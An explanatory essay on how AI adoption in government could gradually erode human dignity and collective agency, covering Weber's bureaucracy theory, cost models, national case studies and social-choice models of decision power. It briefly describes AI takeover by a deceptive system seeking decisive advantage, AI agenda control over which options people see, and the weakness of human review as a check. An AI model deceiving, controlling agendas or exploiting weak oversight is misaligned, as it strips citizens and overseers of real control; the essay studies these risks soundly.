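# AI-Driven Efficiency in Government and the Long-Run Risk to Human Dignity and Agency

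## The concern and the terms it uses

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing share of the work that officials once did alone, such as checking benefit claims, choosing which tax returns to audit or deciding which buildings to inspect first. A system that processes ten thousand files overnight costs less than a department that needs a year for them, and it may make fewer mistakes. Some political theorists and AI researchers worry that, over a long series of decisions to adopt such systems, people could lose their say over how the state treats them and their standing as persons whom somebody in authority has to hear. This could happen without anyone seizing power, and each step could look sensible to the officials who took it.

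The worry runs several claims together. Pulled apart, there are five:

1. For some task of government, AI does better than officials by the measures in use.
2. Because it does better, institutions adopt it.
3. Human judgement in that task shrinks to a formality or disappears.
4. As this happens in task after task, people lose dignity and collective agency.
5. The loss becomes hard, or impossible, to undo.

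*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces a similar path from the transfer of authority, through the erosion of agency, to its permanent loss. The paper is conceptual and contains no data, but its main demand, that each step in such a sequence have its own argument, is sound. If each of the five claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, all five together would have a chance of about 33 per cent, so someone who finds every step likely can still doubt the conclusion. The figure is only an illustration, and it covers only this route. The third claim could also come true without the first, since a government might automate its offices because it is fashionable or because a minister is tired of officials who object.

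### Where the chain can break

Efficiency means getting more of a measured result for the same cost or time, so it leaves out anything that nobody measures. Suppose a benefits office counts the cases it closes each week and the share of its refusals that a tribunal overturns. By those measures, a clerk who spends twenty minutes explaining to a widower why his claim failed has only caused a delay. An AI system could improve both figures, and so make the office more efficient, while making it worse at something its visitors valued.

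Better performance does not guarantee adoption either. Max Weber (1864–1920), the German sociologist whose account of bureaucracy is the closest precursor to this argument, considered bureaucracy technically superior to every earlier alternative. But in the chapter on bureaucracy from *Economy and Society*, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, he observed that it had developed late nearly everywhere. England was slowest because its local notables already ran things well in their own way. A ministry today might delay adopting AI because its existing methods work well, or because a statute requires a human decision.

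The third claim is about judgement rather than labour. Displacement is the replacement of human judgement by AI in making a decision, whether or not a human still signs it. An office that uses AI to find files and summarise letters has not displaced judgement if the caseworker still reads the case and makes up her own mind. Displacement can happen even when every caseworker keeps their job, if they approve whatever the system recommends. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at that American policy institute, describes a less visible form that he calls agenda control. The AI shapes which options people see, without having a vote itself, and people never learn of the options it left out.

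The fourth claim covers two different losses, one of dignity and one of collective agency. Dignity is each person's standing as someone whose life matters and to whom others owe respect. Collective agency is people's practical ability, through their institutions, to set goals, contest decisions and change the arrangements they live under. A state could protect either one without the other. It could give every applicant a patient hearing but leave voters no way to change the rules applied there, or it could run its elections well while its automated systems reject people without giving them a reason or anyone to talk to. Legitimacy is a separate concept, meaning what a coercive public decision procedure needs to have rightful authority. If a court jailed people based on very accurate predictions of what they would do next, its right to jail them would still be an open question.

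Displacement need not cause any of these losses. When a computer calculates income tax from payroll records, no official exercises judgement, but parliament still sets the rate and can change it, and a taxpayer can dispute the figure with a person. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that meaningful agency does not require people to supervise every action or understand every component. Impersonal treatment can even serve dignity, since a clerk who can bend the rules out of sympathy can also bend them for a relative. Weber traced the rise of bureaucracy partly to the democratic demand for equality before the law and to a horror of privilege.

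So the argument depends heavily on the step from the third claim to the fourth, which also moves from a single office to a society. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux describes thousands or millions of reasonable delegations that add up until "no human is really deciding anything". But the effect on collective agency depends on whether the automated decisions include the ones people would need in order to change the rest. A million automatic tax calculations may leave collective agency unchanged, while a single system that decides which complaints reach a minister, or where electoral boundaries run, could severely damage it.

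The last step fails whenever people take back what they gave up, as when a parliament repeals a law or a ministry cancels a contract and hires staff again. Path dependence, where later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise, makes this harder. For example, a ministry picks one supplier's system because it was ready first, and fifteen years later every form and neighbouring database is built around it. Most institutions have such histories and can still change course. Lock-in is a stronger condition, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. It is not bad in itself, since people who entrench a bill of rights are trying to bring it about.

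### Low influence and lost influence

Discussions of the fifth claim often conflate three conditions. People may have little influence now, they may be able to regain it only with great difficulty, or they may have lost it permanently.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer some notation that helps with the two ends of this range. Let H(t) stand for the influence people have at time t, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Let F be some process that puts that influence at risk, and let Q be the probability, given F, that people avoid losing it permanently:

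Q = 1 − P(permanent loss | F)

H describes a state of affairs and Q describes its prospects, so one can be high while the other is low or falling. If a bankrupt city hands its budget to an AI system for one year, under a statute that expires automatically, H for budget decisions is close to 0 during that year while Q stays close to 1. A rich democracy with lively elections might have a high H today and a falling Q if it is giving up the institutions it would need later. The Sienickis do not claim they can measure H, and they describe its range as an orientation, not a calibrated scale.

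The middle condition is harder to infer from either number. A pensions ministry that dismissed its assessors long ago may need ten years of training and a great deal of money before it can operate without AI. Citizens have little influence over pensions during those ten years, but that loss of influence is not permanent.

Discussions of losing human agency can easily blur the difference between a permanent loss and one that is expensive to reverse. Asked how the loss would become irreversible, Boudreaux gave RAND three reasons: AIs in control would have to decide to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be costly and complex. Only the first, as stated, is a reason to think the loss would be permanent. People can relearn skills and pay the costs of removing AI, however slowly, unless something also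 prevents them from trying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) refers to an "effectively irreversible" loss in its abstract and a "global and permanent" one in its summary. If a loss is merely expensive to reverse, a government can prepare by keeping records and trained staff, and may reasonably judge the benefits worth the risk. If it is permanent, there is a case for not taking the step that risks it at all.

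### Takeovers and coups

Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI has dealt with more sudden events. In an AI takeover, a system with goals its makers did not intend acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage over humanity, perhaps after deceiving people for some time. In a coup, a small group seizes the state unlawfully. AI could help the group by doing the work of the soldiers, police and clerks whose cooperation coups have always needed.

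The concern about efficient government could come true even if AI systems do exactly what they are instructed to do and ministers obey the law. This is why Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would not be enough to align each AI system with its designers' intentions, which is the aim of much technical safety research. Citizens could also find the loss harder to notice than a takeover or a coup, which happens at a definite time and leaves people aware that they have lost something or are fighting over it. In Boudreaux's account, the loss might at first feel like relief, because decisions seem to be getting easier.

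The three dangers have different causes, but one can lead to another. In his chapter in *The Anthropology of the State*, Weber remarked that anybody who learns to control a bureaucracy can easily make it work for them. An occupying enemy need only replace the top officials. When Bismarck resigned as chancellor, he was surprised that the ministers he had trained to depend on him carried on unconcerned, as if one official had simply replaced another. Weber thought this was why coups had replaced revolutions. A state that had handed its routine decisions to AI for honest reasons could be just as easy for a usurper to control, with fewer people in a position to refuse an order.

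### From Weber to gradual disempowerment

Weber made something like all five claims about trained officials rather than AI. He argued that the decisive reason for bureaucracy's advance was its "purely technical superiority". It was faster, more precise and often cheaper than older forms of administration, and he compared its advantage to that of machines over hand production. He thought bureaucracy developed more perfectly the more it was "dehumanized", meaning that officials kept love, hatred and all other personal feelings out of their work. Whoever was nominally in charge of these officials, whether a king, a parliament or the people, was a "dilettante facing the expert".

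Weber (1909), in a speech to the Association for Social Policy in Vienna published as *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*, argued that if faultless technical administration were the highest and only goal, society should get rid of everything except a hierarchy of officials who work as "soullessly" as any machine. Weber was attacking the premise that it should be the only goal. Weber's *Parliament and Government in Germany*, from the First World War, warns that bureaucracy and the factory machine are together building "the housing of that future serfdom". People may have to submit to it, Weber wrote, if they treat good administration and provision by officials as the only value in running their affairs.

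The German word translated as "housing", *Gehäuse*, also appears in Weber's most famous image, the "iron cage" of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*. "Iron cage" is the American sociologist Talcott Parsons's translation, which Baehr (2001), in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, compares with the more literal "shell as hard as steel". The choice affects the fifth claim, because a prisoner can leave a cage when somebody opens the door, but a creature that has lived in a shell may not survive outside it. The shell better fits the fear Weber expressed in his Vienna speech, published in translation as *Max Weber on Social "Bureaucratization"* (1909), that people will come to need "order" and nothing else, and be helpless when torn out of it.

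Weber's account has limits as a forecast. His evidence for permanence was that history showed no case of a bureaucracy disappearing, once it had sole dominance, unless the whole culture around it disappeared too. That evidence comes from a handful of old empires, and it allows that such bureaucracies could end. Weber also recognized that being indispensable is not enough to confer power, since slaves did not rule every economy that relied on them. He therefore left open whether officials were gaining power in modern states, and he looked to a strong parliament, able to examine the administration and remove its leaders, as a counterweight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Weber denied any universal law of history and thought calculable institutions widened individual freedom as well as curtailing it. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics,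 reports that most of the literature regards the model as largely flawed. The model was an ideal type, a deliberately purified picture that real offices do not fully match.

The picture has nonetheless returned with AI. *Digital technologies, artificial intelligence, and bureaucratic transformation* uses Weber to explain why public bureaucracies in many countries have not withered away under new technology, as some observers forecast. One large difference is that Weber's machine consisted of people, who could resign, leak or stall. Weber considered this a weak check, since a single official can neither start the machine nor stop it. A whole civil service can resist more effectively, but a state that no longer needs one loses that check too.

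In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher shifted the discussion from bureaucrats to software. He used "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions, and argued that it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions even apart from privacy concerns. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues used "gradual disempowerment" for the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without a sudden seizure of power. Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon have since modelled such a loss at RAND, using the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. RAND is now developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

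## Why governments replace human judgement with machines

The second of the five claims, that institutions adopt AI because it does better, covers two processes. A finance officer may compare the costs of human and machine decisions and choose the cheaper option. Or, without anyone making that comparison, organisations that run on AI may outgrow the others until they make up most of the total. The cost comparison is a strong pressure, and it can favour the machine even where the machine's judgement is worse. The growth argument is weaker than it looks, at least for public agencies, whose survival seldom depends on their efficiency.

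### What a human decision costs

Take an invented council that decides applications for housing support. An official's decision costs £50 and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. A machine's costs £2 and is wrong 4 per cent of the time. Each error costs £500, counting the appeal, the corrected payment and the harm to the applicant. The full cost of a decision is its price plus the expected cost of error:

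Official: £50 + (0.05 × £500) = £75

Machine: £2 + (0.04 × £500) = £22

The council saves £53 a case by switching to the machine. That figure already accounts for accuracy, so anyone who wants to keep the official must think human judgement is worth at least £53 a case for other reasons. If developers cut the machine's error rate to 1 per cent, its full cost falls to £7 a case and human judgement must be worth at least £68, even though the official does her job as well as before.

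Of the original £53 saving, £48 comes from the difference in price and only £5 from the difference in error rates. The machine could be wrong 14 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as the official, and still cost less overall. Even a machine that cost nothing and never erred would raise the saving only to £75, so in this example most of the pressure to replace officials comes with the first adequate system, and later improvements add little.

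Accuracy matters more when mistakes are expensive. If each error cost £5,000, the official's full cost would be £300 and the machine's £202, and cutting the machine's error rate to 1 per cent would widen the gap from £98 to £248. The case for the machine on its merits is strongest in such decisions, but people also resist it most there. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study of American agencies, reports that research shows people prefer dealing with other people over automated systems, especially for consequential decisions.

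The example also assumes that the council counts the whole £500, but it may not, because much of that cost falls on the applicant. A family that accepts a wrongful refusal without appealing saves the council money. A council that compared only the £50 it spends on an official's decision with the £2 it spends on the machine's would record a saving of £48 whatever the machine's error rate. It would do so even if the machine were wrong 20 per cent of the time, when its full cost would be £102 against the official's £75. Careful accounting would catch this, but governments do not always do it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) says that too many leaders of American states accept claims about AI's benefits at face value and decide how to use a system without asking whether they should.

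### Missing from the spreadsheet

Even a council that counted every error properly would probably leave out some things, such as the value of a hearing. An applicant may value a hearing even when the answer is no, but it appears in the accounts only as staff time, as does the clerk's talk with the widower.

Audits can treat an official's use of discretion as a mistake. Suppose an official accepts a late form from a man who was in hospital on the day of the deadline. Auditors who score decisions against the written rules will count this as an error. Her recorded mistakes may then include some of her best decisions, along with any favours she did for friends. A council could add an exception for hospital stays to its software, but it would have to anticipate the need for one.

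Public understanding is the hardest of these goods to value. When officials decide cases, a few hundred people in a town know how the rules work in practice, and they talk to councillors, journalists and neighbours. Automating every case could end that shared knowledge, but because no single case causes the loss, evaluating automation one case at a time will never account for it.

The spreadsheet can also understate the case for the machine by leaving out the cost of delay. Suppose the official takes eight weeks to reach a case, the machine decides at once, and each week of waiting costs an applicant £10 in borrowing and worry. That adds £80 to the cost of the official's decision, so human judgement must now be worth £133 to make up the difference. A family that waits most of a year for a correct decision may have lost its home by the time it arrives. Defenders of human judgement who want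 the spreadsheet to count hearings should accept that it must count queues too.

For many decisions, such as whether to grant a parking permit, £53 is too much to pay to involve an official. But the council could let the machine decide every case and allow any applicant to ask for an official to decide again. If one in ten asked, and the officials corrected no errors, the average cost would be £27 (£2 for the machine, £20 for errors and £5 for the officials), and the council would still keep £48 of its £53 saving.

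Governments that want to save money have a strong reason to stop having officials decide every case, but only a weak reason to stop making them available on request. Keeping them available would still be vulnerable to the next round of cuts, because these officials would handle a tenth of the cases but account for nearly a fifth of the cost.

### Organisations that outgrow their rivals

The argument from competition does not need anyone to do these sums. Suppose that human-run and machine-run bodies each make up half of some total, such as spending or output, and that the machine-run ones grow two percentage points a year faster. After t years, the human-run share is:

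share = 1 / (1 + e^(0.02t))

Human-run bodies would then have about 27 per cent of the total after 50 years and 12 per cent after 100. This could happen without any of them closing or shrinking. If they all grew by 1 per cent a year, they would be 2.7 times as large after a century but still have only 12 per cent of the total.

The result depends heavily on the size of the gap and how long it lasts. With a gap of one point, the human-run share is still 38 per cent after 50 years. With a gap of five points, it is below 8 per cent. If the human-run bodies catch up after ten years, their share levels off at 45 per cent. The result also depends on the assumptions that the two kinds of body remain separate, that more efficient bodies turn their advantage into growth, and that no law interferes.

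Firms in an open market come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but government departments do not. A country has one tax authority, and no rival takes over its taxpayers if it is slow. Parliament sets the authority's budget, and may shrink it the year after it finds a cheaper way of working, or increase it if the backlog grows, so becoming more efficient can leave the authority smaller.

Competition still reaches the state in other ways. States compete with each other for investment and in war, and a state that depended less on its citizens' work would compete on different terms. Suppliers compete for government contracts, and their survival is at stake, so an agency with no rivals of its own may still talk to their salespeople every week. Brookings found that outside contractors were involved in 72 per cent of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed the origin.

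AI seems to spread among governments mainly by imitation. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in April 2026 that using AI in the public sector was "not a choice but a matter of survival". His ministry's plans at the time included automatic summary tables for budget requests and help with meeting minutes, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), but neither seems essential to the ministry's survival. The National's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to export AI-powered government services worldwide* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi set up a venture in October to sell its AI-powered services to other governments.

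Copying could make displacement much faster than a two-point growth gap would allow, because an agency can buy a system in a year or two. But it also makes displacement less certain, because an agency can choose not to copy, whereas a firm losing its customers has no such choice.

Rules can change the payoff too. In the council's case, a law that required testing, monitoring and a right of appeal would make the official cheaper again if it added more than £53 to the cost of each automated decision. American agencies faced a broadly similar rule in April 2026, when they had to make their "high-impact" uses of AI meet minimum safeguards or end those uses. Several agencies edited their public inventories around that time, and FedScoop, a federal technology news site, reported that some of them removed the high-impact label.

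Agencies can now more easily remove the label that marks an AI system as high-impact. Under President Biden, they had to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed this to systems whose output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Still, 85 per cent of the matched uses that agencies had previously flagged kept a high-impact label.

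In August, the US Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category subject to stricter rules (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). Under such a rule, the cheapest arrangement is often for a machine to make the recommendation and an official to sign it.

### What governments had handed over by late 2026

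Abu Dhabi, the capital emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has the boldest programme. It plans to spend 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) on digital services by 2027 and to become the first "AI-native" government. Since October 2025, the AutoGov feature in the government's TAMM app has renewed licences, paid bills and booked routine health appointments for residents who authorise it. *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026) quotes Ruba Al Hassan, a senior official, on the appeal of never having to think about her car registration again.

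Wesam Lootah, who runs the emirate's digital government, told Yovchev (2026), in *TAMM & AI in Government*, that more than 100 AI uses were live across more than 40 public bodies, with over 200 in development. TAMM handles more than 17 million transactions a year, and Lootah said 96 per cent of them were "completed autonomously". That is his own figure, and it is a poor guide to how much human judgement machines have replaced, because it includes transactions, such as paying a parking fine, that never required an official's judgement.

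Abu Dhabi says that people still make the decisions that require judgement. More than 10,000 physicians use AI to see a patient's history and risk of conditions such as diabetes, but the doctor decides on diagnosis and treatment. The software still influences what the doctor looks at first, which is a mild case of what Boudreaux called agenda control. Not all of this is as optional as AutoGov. Health facilities can share records through the emirate's exchange without a patient's written consent, and Rashid found it unclear whether patients could refuse AI analysis of their records while still letting doctors use those records for treatment.

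The UAE's federal government has announced a larger plan to move 50 per cent of its operations, services and tasks within two years to "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step work on their own. More than 100 officials attended a workshop in August to launch the strategy and policy part of the project, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* reports that 17 partners had joined by late November. Both reports describe intentions, and the target will be hard to check because a licence renewal and a draft of national water policy could each count as one task.

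Other governments may struggle to follow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life*, calls it "a model no democracy can copy". That is probably too strong for the app, which is now for sale, but partly right about the conditions behind it. Rashid attributes the emirate's progress partly to money and partly to its authority to make public bodies take part. When visiting delegations ask how Abu Dhabi got its departments to cooperate, Al Hassan describes meetings of eight government groups that agree on the goal before they meet, an agreement most democracies would have to do without.

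Albania's AI "minister" is much more limited than the headlines suggested. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an avatar that began as a chatbot on the government's services portal, as a member of his cabinet and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Five months later, Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was technically still a chatbot. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert quoted in the article, said there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. The court case concerns the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, who says she never agreed to become a minister.

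Diella was still not handling tenders in the second half of 2026. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, quotes the economy minister's aim to bring AI into public procurement by the autumn of the following year. In November, Rama announced a second virtual assistant for procurement, Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

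Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). If the charges are true, Albania has a strong reason to want less human discretion in procurement, but also a reason to ask who would control the software that replaced officials' judgement.

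The United States publishes the most detailed figures. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025 and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. Global Government Forum puts the growth since 2024 at 105 per cent, while Brookings, which starts from a larger count for 2024, puts it at 69 per cent. Nearly 60 per cent of the uses whose stage is known were pilots or had not yet reached the pilot stage. The count is rough because some agencies listed statistical programming languages as uses of AI, occasionally more than once, and the Pentagon and intelligence agencies do not have to report.

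Agencies classed 445 uses, about one in eight, as high-impact, meaning that their output is supposed to be the principal basis for an outcome. This is the most useful number for judging how far machines displace human judgement, but it is uncertain because agencies interpret the test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement left the label off tools that were not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection applied it to tools that were not the sole basis. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals.

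Government agencies are adopting AI more slowly than the council's calculations would suggest. Brookings blames a shortage of skilled staff, cautious managers, procurement rules and public distrust. Fewer than 3 per cent of the federal government's advertisements for technical jobs since 2016 mention AI skills. Agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before they receive the money, and by then a better model has usually replaced the one they planned for.

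State governments' AI systems may matter more to ordinary Americans than the federal systems in these inventories. The Federation of American Scientists points to AI systems whose decisions about food assistance, disability payments and enrolment in the public health insurance programme Medicaid can affect tens of millions of people on low incomes.

British civil servants use AI mostly as an assistant. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* lists government-built tools that transcribe meetings (Minute), help with urban planning (Extract) and sort responses to public consultations (Consult). The responsible department classes Consult as a productivity tool. That is fair as far as staff time goes, but a consultation is also a way for people to object to government plans. A tool that groups ten thousand objections into themes has some influence over which ones a minister reads,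 so it also bears on collective agency.

### What citizens and officials have gained

The clearest gains are shorter waits and less paperwork. According to Lootah, TAMM is a single app that has replaced visits to government offices and a search through some 80 websites and apps. Facial recognition has helped shorten queues at American airports. The benefit to each person is modest, but many people receive it, and those with the least free time and money probably benefit most from not waiting all morning in a queue.

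Evidence that AI saves officials' time is more mixed. In the last three months of 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to about 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade also trialled Copilot over those months, with 1,000 licences, and its evaluators found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity.

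The two results are compatible, because people may overestimate the time they save, or save it and spend it on work that nobody measures. Both trials tested software now two years old. Today's agents can finish whole tasks that Copilot could only help with, so the null result is weak evidence about what a department could save in 2026. Neither trial covered decisions on citizens' cases.

Automation could do more good by reducing arbitrary refusals than by saving time, because human decisions can be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another in the same building. A system that applied one standard to everyone would remove this variation between judges. Its decisions could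 still be wrong, since it could consistently refuse everyone, and automated schemes in the Netherlands and Australia have done serious harm on a large scale. Abu Dhabi's transaction counts and the American inventories do not measure whether refusals have become less arbitrary, so for now this benefit is a reasonable hope with little data behind it.

AI could also give officials more time for the people they serve. Al Naqbi (2026), in *We need AI to make government more human, not less*, predicts that AI will free government employees in Abu Dhabi for more complex human tasks. Some evidence from American airports supports this. A survey of more than 13,000 travellers found that opinions of the airport security agency had improved because of how its staff communicated with people, rather than because of facial recognition. Brookings suggests that the technology may have taken over some of the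 tedious work and left staff with more attention to give travellers.

Whether other agencies see the same effect depends on what they do with the hours they save. A manager can use them to give staff more time with applicants or to employ fewer staff, but the council's spreadsheet records only the payroll savings. The Trump administration explicitly linked AI to cuts in the federal workforce, which Brookings thinks may have made staff more reluctant to adopt tools that could have freed them from routine work.

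## How officials can keep their posts and lose the decision

A housing officer who signs forty refusals in a morning may not have decided any of them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a person can stay responsible for a final decision while the system she works with changes what she pays attention to and how confident she feels. Staff lists and signatures cannot show this, so measuring displacement requires other evidence.

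### Who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. They start from decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. Some decisive coalitions have more members than they need. If three votes carry a motion, for example, a group of four can lose any one member and still win. A minimal coalition stops being decisive if any one member leaves.

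Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways AI reduces human agency. Fewer people may take part in a decision (disenfranchisement), AI systems may gain decision-making power (AI enfranchisement), or AI may choose which options people see (agenda control).

In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members can carry a motion. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. Suppose AI systems replace its members one at a time.

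| AI members | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members and three humans, nine of the ten minimal coalitions include an AI, but all ten include a human. The three humans can also settle any question by agreeing among themselves. Replacing one of them with a third AI member removes both protections. The AI members can then decide any question on their own, while the two remaining humans need the support of at least one AI. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three members each, so the change is visible only in who belongs to them.

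Humans can lose most of their power before that third seat changes hands. The table counts AI members as separate voters, but two systems running on the same model may vote alike nearly every time. If the two AI members always agree, they need only one human vote to win, so they lose only when all three humans vote against them. If each human voted by tossing a coin, the AI pair would win seven times in eight.

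Few governments are likely to give software a seat on a committee, and even Albania's AI "minister" appears to be a chatbot that was given the title. But software can share in a decision without a seat. If a benefits office pays a claim only when both a caseworker and a fraud-detection system clear it, the two form the only minimal coalition (the smallest group that can approve payment), and the system has a veto.

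AI can lead to disenfranchisement without having a vote. A city might cut a committee from five people to three because software now does the preparatory work, and any two members could then settle a question. If the city later cut the committee to one, that official would decide alone.

In the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, this extends to every choice a society makes, with a single minimal coalition decisive for all of them. Any group that wins a vote must then contain that coalition. People outside it cannot change any outcome by voting, and each member has a veto.

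The coalition could be one AI system, but a human dictator would also fit the description. So would a village council that acts only when all its members agree, since its one minimal coalition is the whole council. A single minimal coalition is therefore alarming only if it is small or has no people in it, so anyone using the model needs all three measures together. Moon and Boudreaux treat the end state as irreversible, but the arrangement of coalitions does not explain why people could not change it back. Explaining that requires further claims, such as that people have lost the skills they would need.

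Applying the model to a real state would also take a lot of work. A refusal of benefits may pass through a caseworker, a manager, a tribunal and a minister, each of whom can settle only some questions, and an analyst would have to decide which of them count as participants. The model is more useful for showing how control can shift than for scoring a country.

### Votes that change nothing

Agenda control can leave every human vote in place. Suppose five councillors, all human, must choose between housing, a clinic and a park for a vacant site:

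- Two prefer housing, then the clinic, then the park.
- Two prefer the clinic, then the park, then housing.
- One prefers the park, then housing, then the clinic.

Suppose five councillors must choose between housing, a clinic and a park. In head-to-head votes, housing beats the clinic by three to two, the clinic beats the park by four to one, and the park beats housing by three to two. If software draws up a shortlist of two, the option it leaves out determines the result. Housing wins if the park is left out, the clinic wins if housing is left out, and the park wins if the clinic is left out. Even if the councillors vote honestly and their votes are counted correctly, whoever configured the software could have picked any of the three results in advance.

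This example depends on the councillors' preferences running in a circle. If one option could beat each of the others, the software would have no such power as long as the shortlist included that option, but it could still leave the option out. The councillors would notice a missing park if there were only three options, but they would be much less likely to notice one missing proposal out of four hundred, and long lists are the main reason to use such software.

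The committee's ten minimal coalitions are the same before and after the software arrives, so a count of human votes would not show the change. An analyst could detect the change by treating the software as a sixth participant. No option can win unless the software lists it, so every minimal coalition then consists of three councillors and the software. The councillors could remove the software's veto by giving themselves the right to add any proposal back to the list, provided they could find out what it had left out.

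Human officials who write briefings have always had some power over the decision, because the minister chooses among the options they present. Weber described the politician in this position as a "dilettante facing the expert." But a minister can also ask several civil servants who disagree with each other, and one of them may mention an option the briefing omitted. If every department used the same model to draft its briefings, the minister could lose that protection without any official intending it.

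### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

The usual safeguard is to have a person check the machine's output, and many laws require it. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He concluded that people could not reliably do what the policies required, because they both deferred to algorithms and overrode them at the wrong times. He argued that requiring oversight therefore gave governments a false sense of security and helped agencies and suppliers avoid blame for harm the algorithms caused.

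The first of these failures is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, to online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. The studies that did find bias in experts doing realistic tasks had much weaker evidence for it.

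That is some comfort for a ministry with trained staff, but caseworkers, like the online workers, may be rewarded for speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. A benefits office creates the same extra effort if its staff can approve a recommendation with one click but must write a memo to reject it. One condition for real oversight listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is that overriding the system must not harm a reviewer's career when her employer measures how many cases she gets through.

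Employers have a financial reason to break that condition. Suppose the £50 that the housing council spends on an official's decision pays for an hour of her work. If she spends an hour reviewing each of the machine's £2 decisions, each case costs the council £52 and it saves nothing. If she spends three minutes, each case costs £4.50, and nearly all the saving comes from the reading she no longer does.

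Reviewers can also override too often, which is a separate problem, and the evidence from courts shows both kinds of failure. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study, people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone, so they would have done better to override it less.

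Judges also vary in how they use AI advice. In one trial they followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, but several other studies report that people often override AI recommendations. One study in the review found that black convicts tended to receive longer sentences, which suggests that prejudice may explain some overrides. Another found that some judges outperformed the algorithm. A court that stopped its judges from overriding would prevent some discrimination but also lose the better decisions of those judges.

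Officials' deference to a machine also does not always grow with time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Megan Stevenson, which found that Kentucky judges changed their bail decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old habits. This is a problem for anyone who hoped the tool would make those decisions more consistent.

Overriding a machine's decisions is hard to get right. The council's machine is wrong in 4 per cent of cases, or 40 out of 1,000 decisions. A reviewer who caught half the errors and wrongly overturned only 2 per cent of the correct decisions would fix 20 cases and spoil about 19, so her careful work would leave the council's accuracy almost unchanged. If developers then cut the machine's error rate to 1 per cent and she reviewed as well as before, she would fix 5 cases and spoil about 20. The council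 would then have about 25 errors, where the machine alone would have made 10.

Some of the decisions she "spoils" may be exceptions that the rules don't cover, like the late form from the man in hospital. But a finance officer looking at the figures will see a reviewer who costs money and adds mistakes. As machines improve, the accuracy argument for routine human review weakens, unless reviewers can concentrate on cases where they have information the machine lacks.

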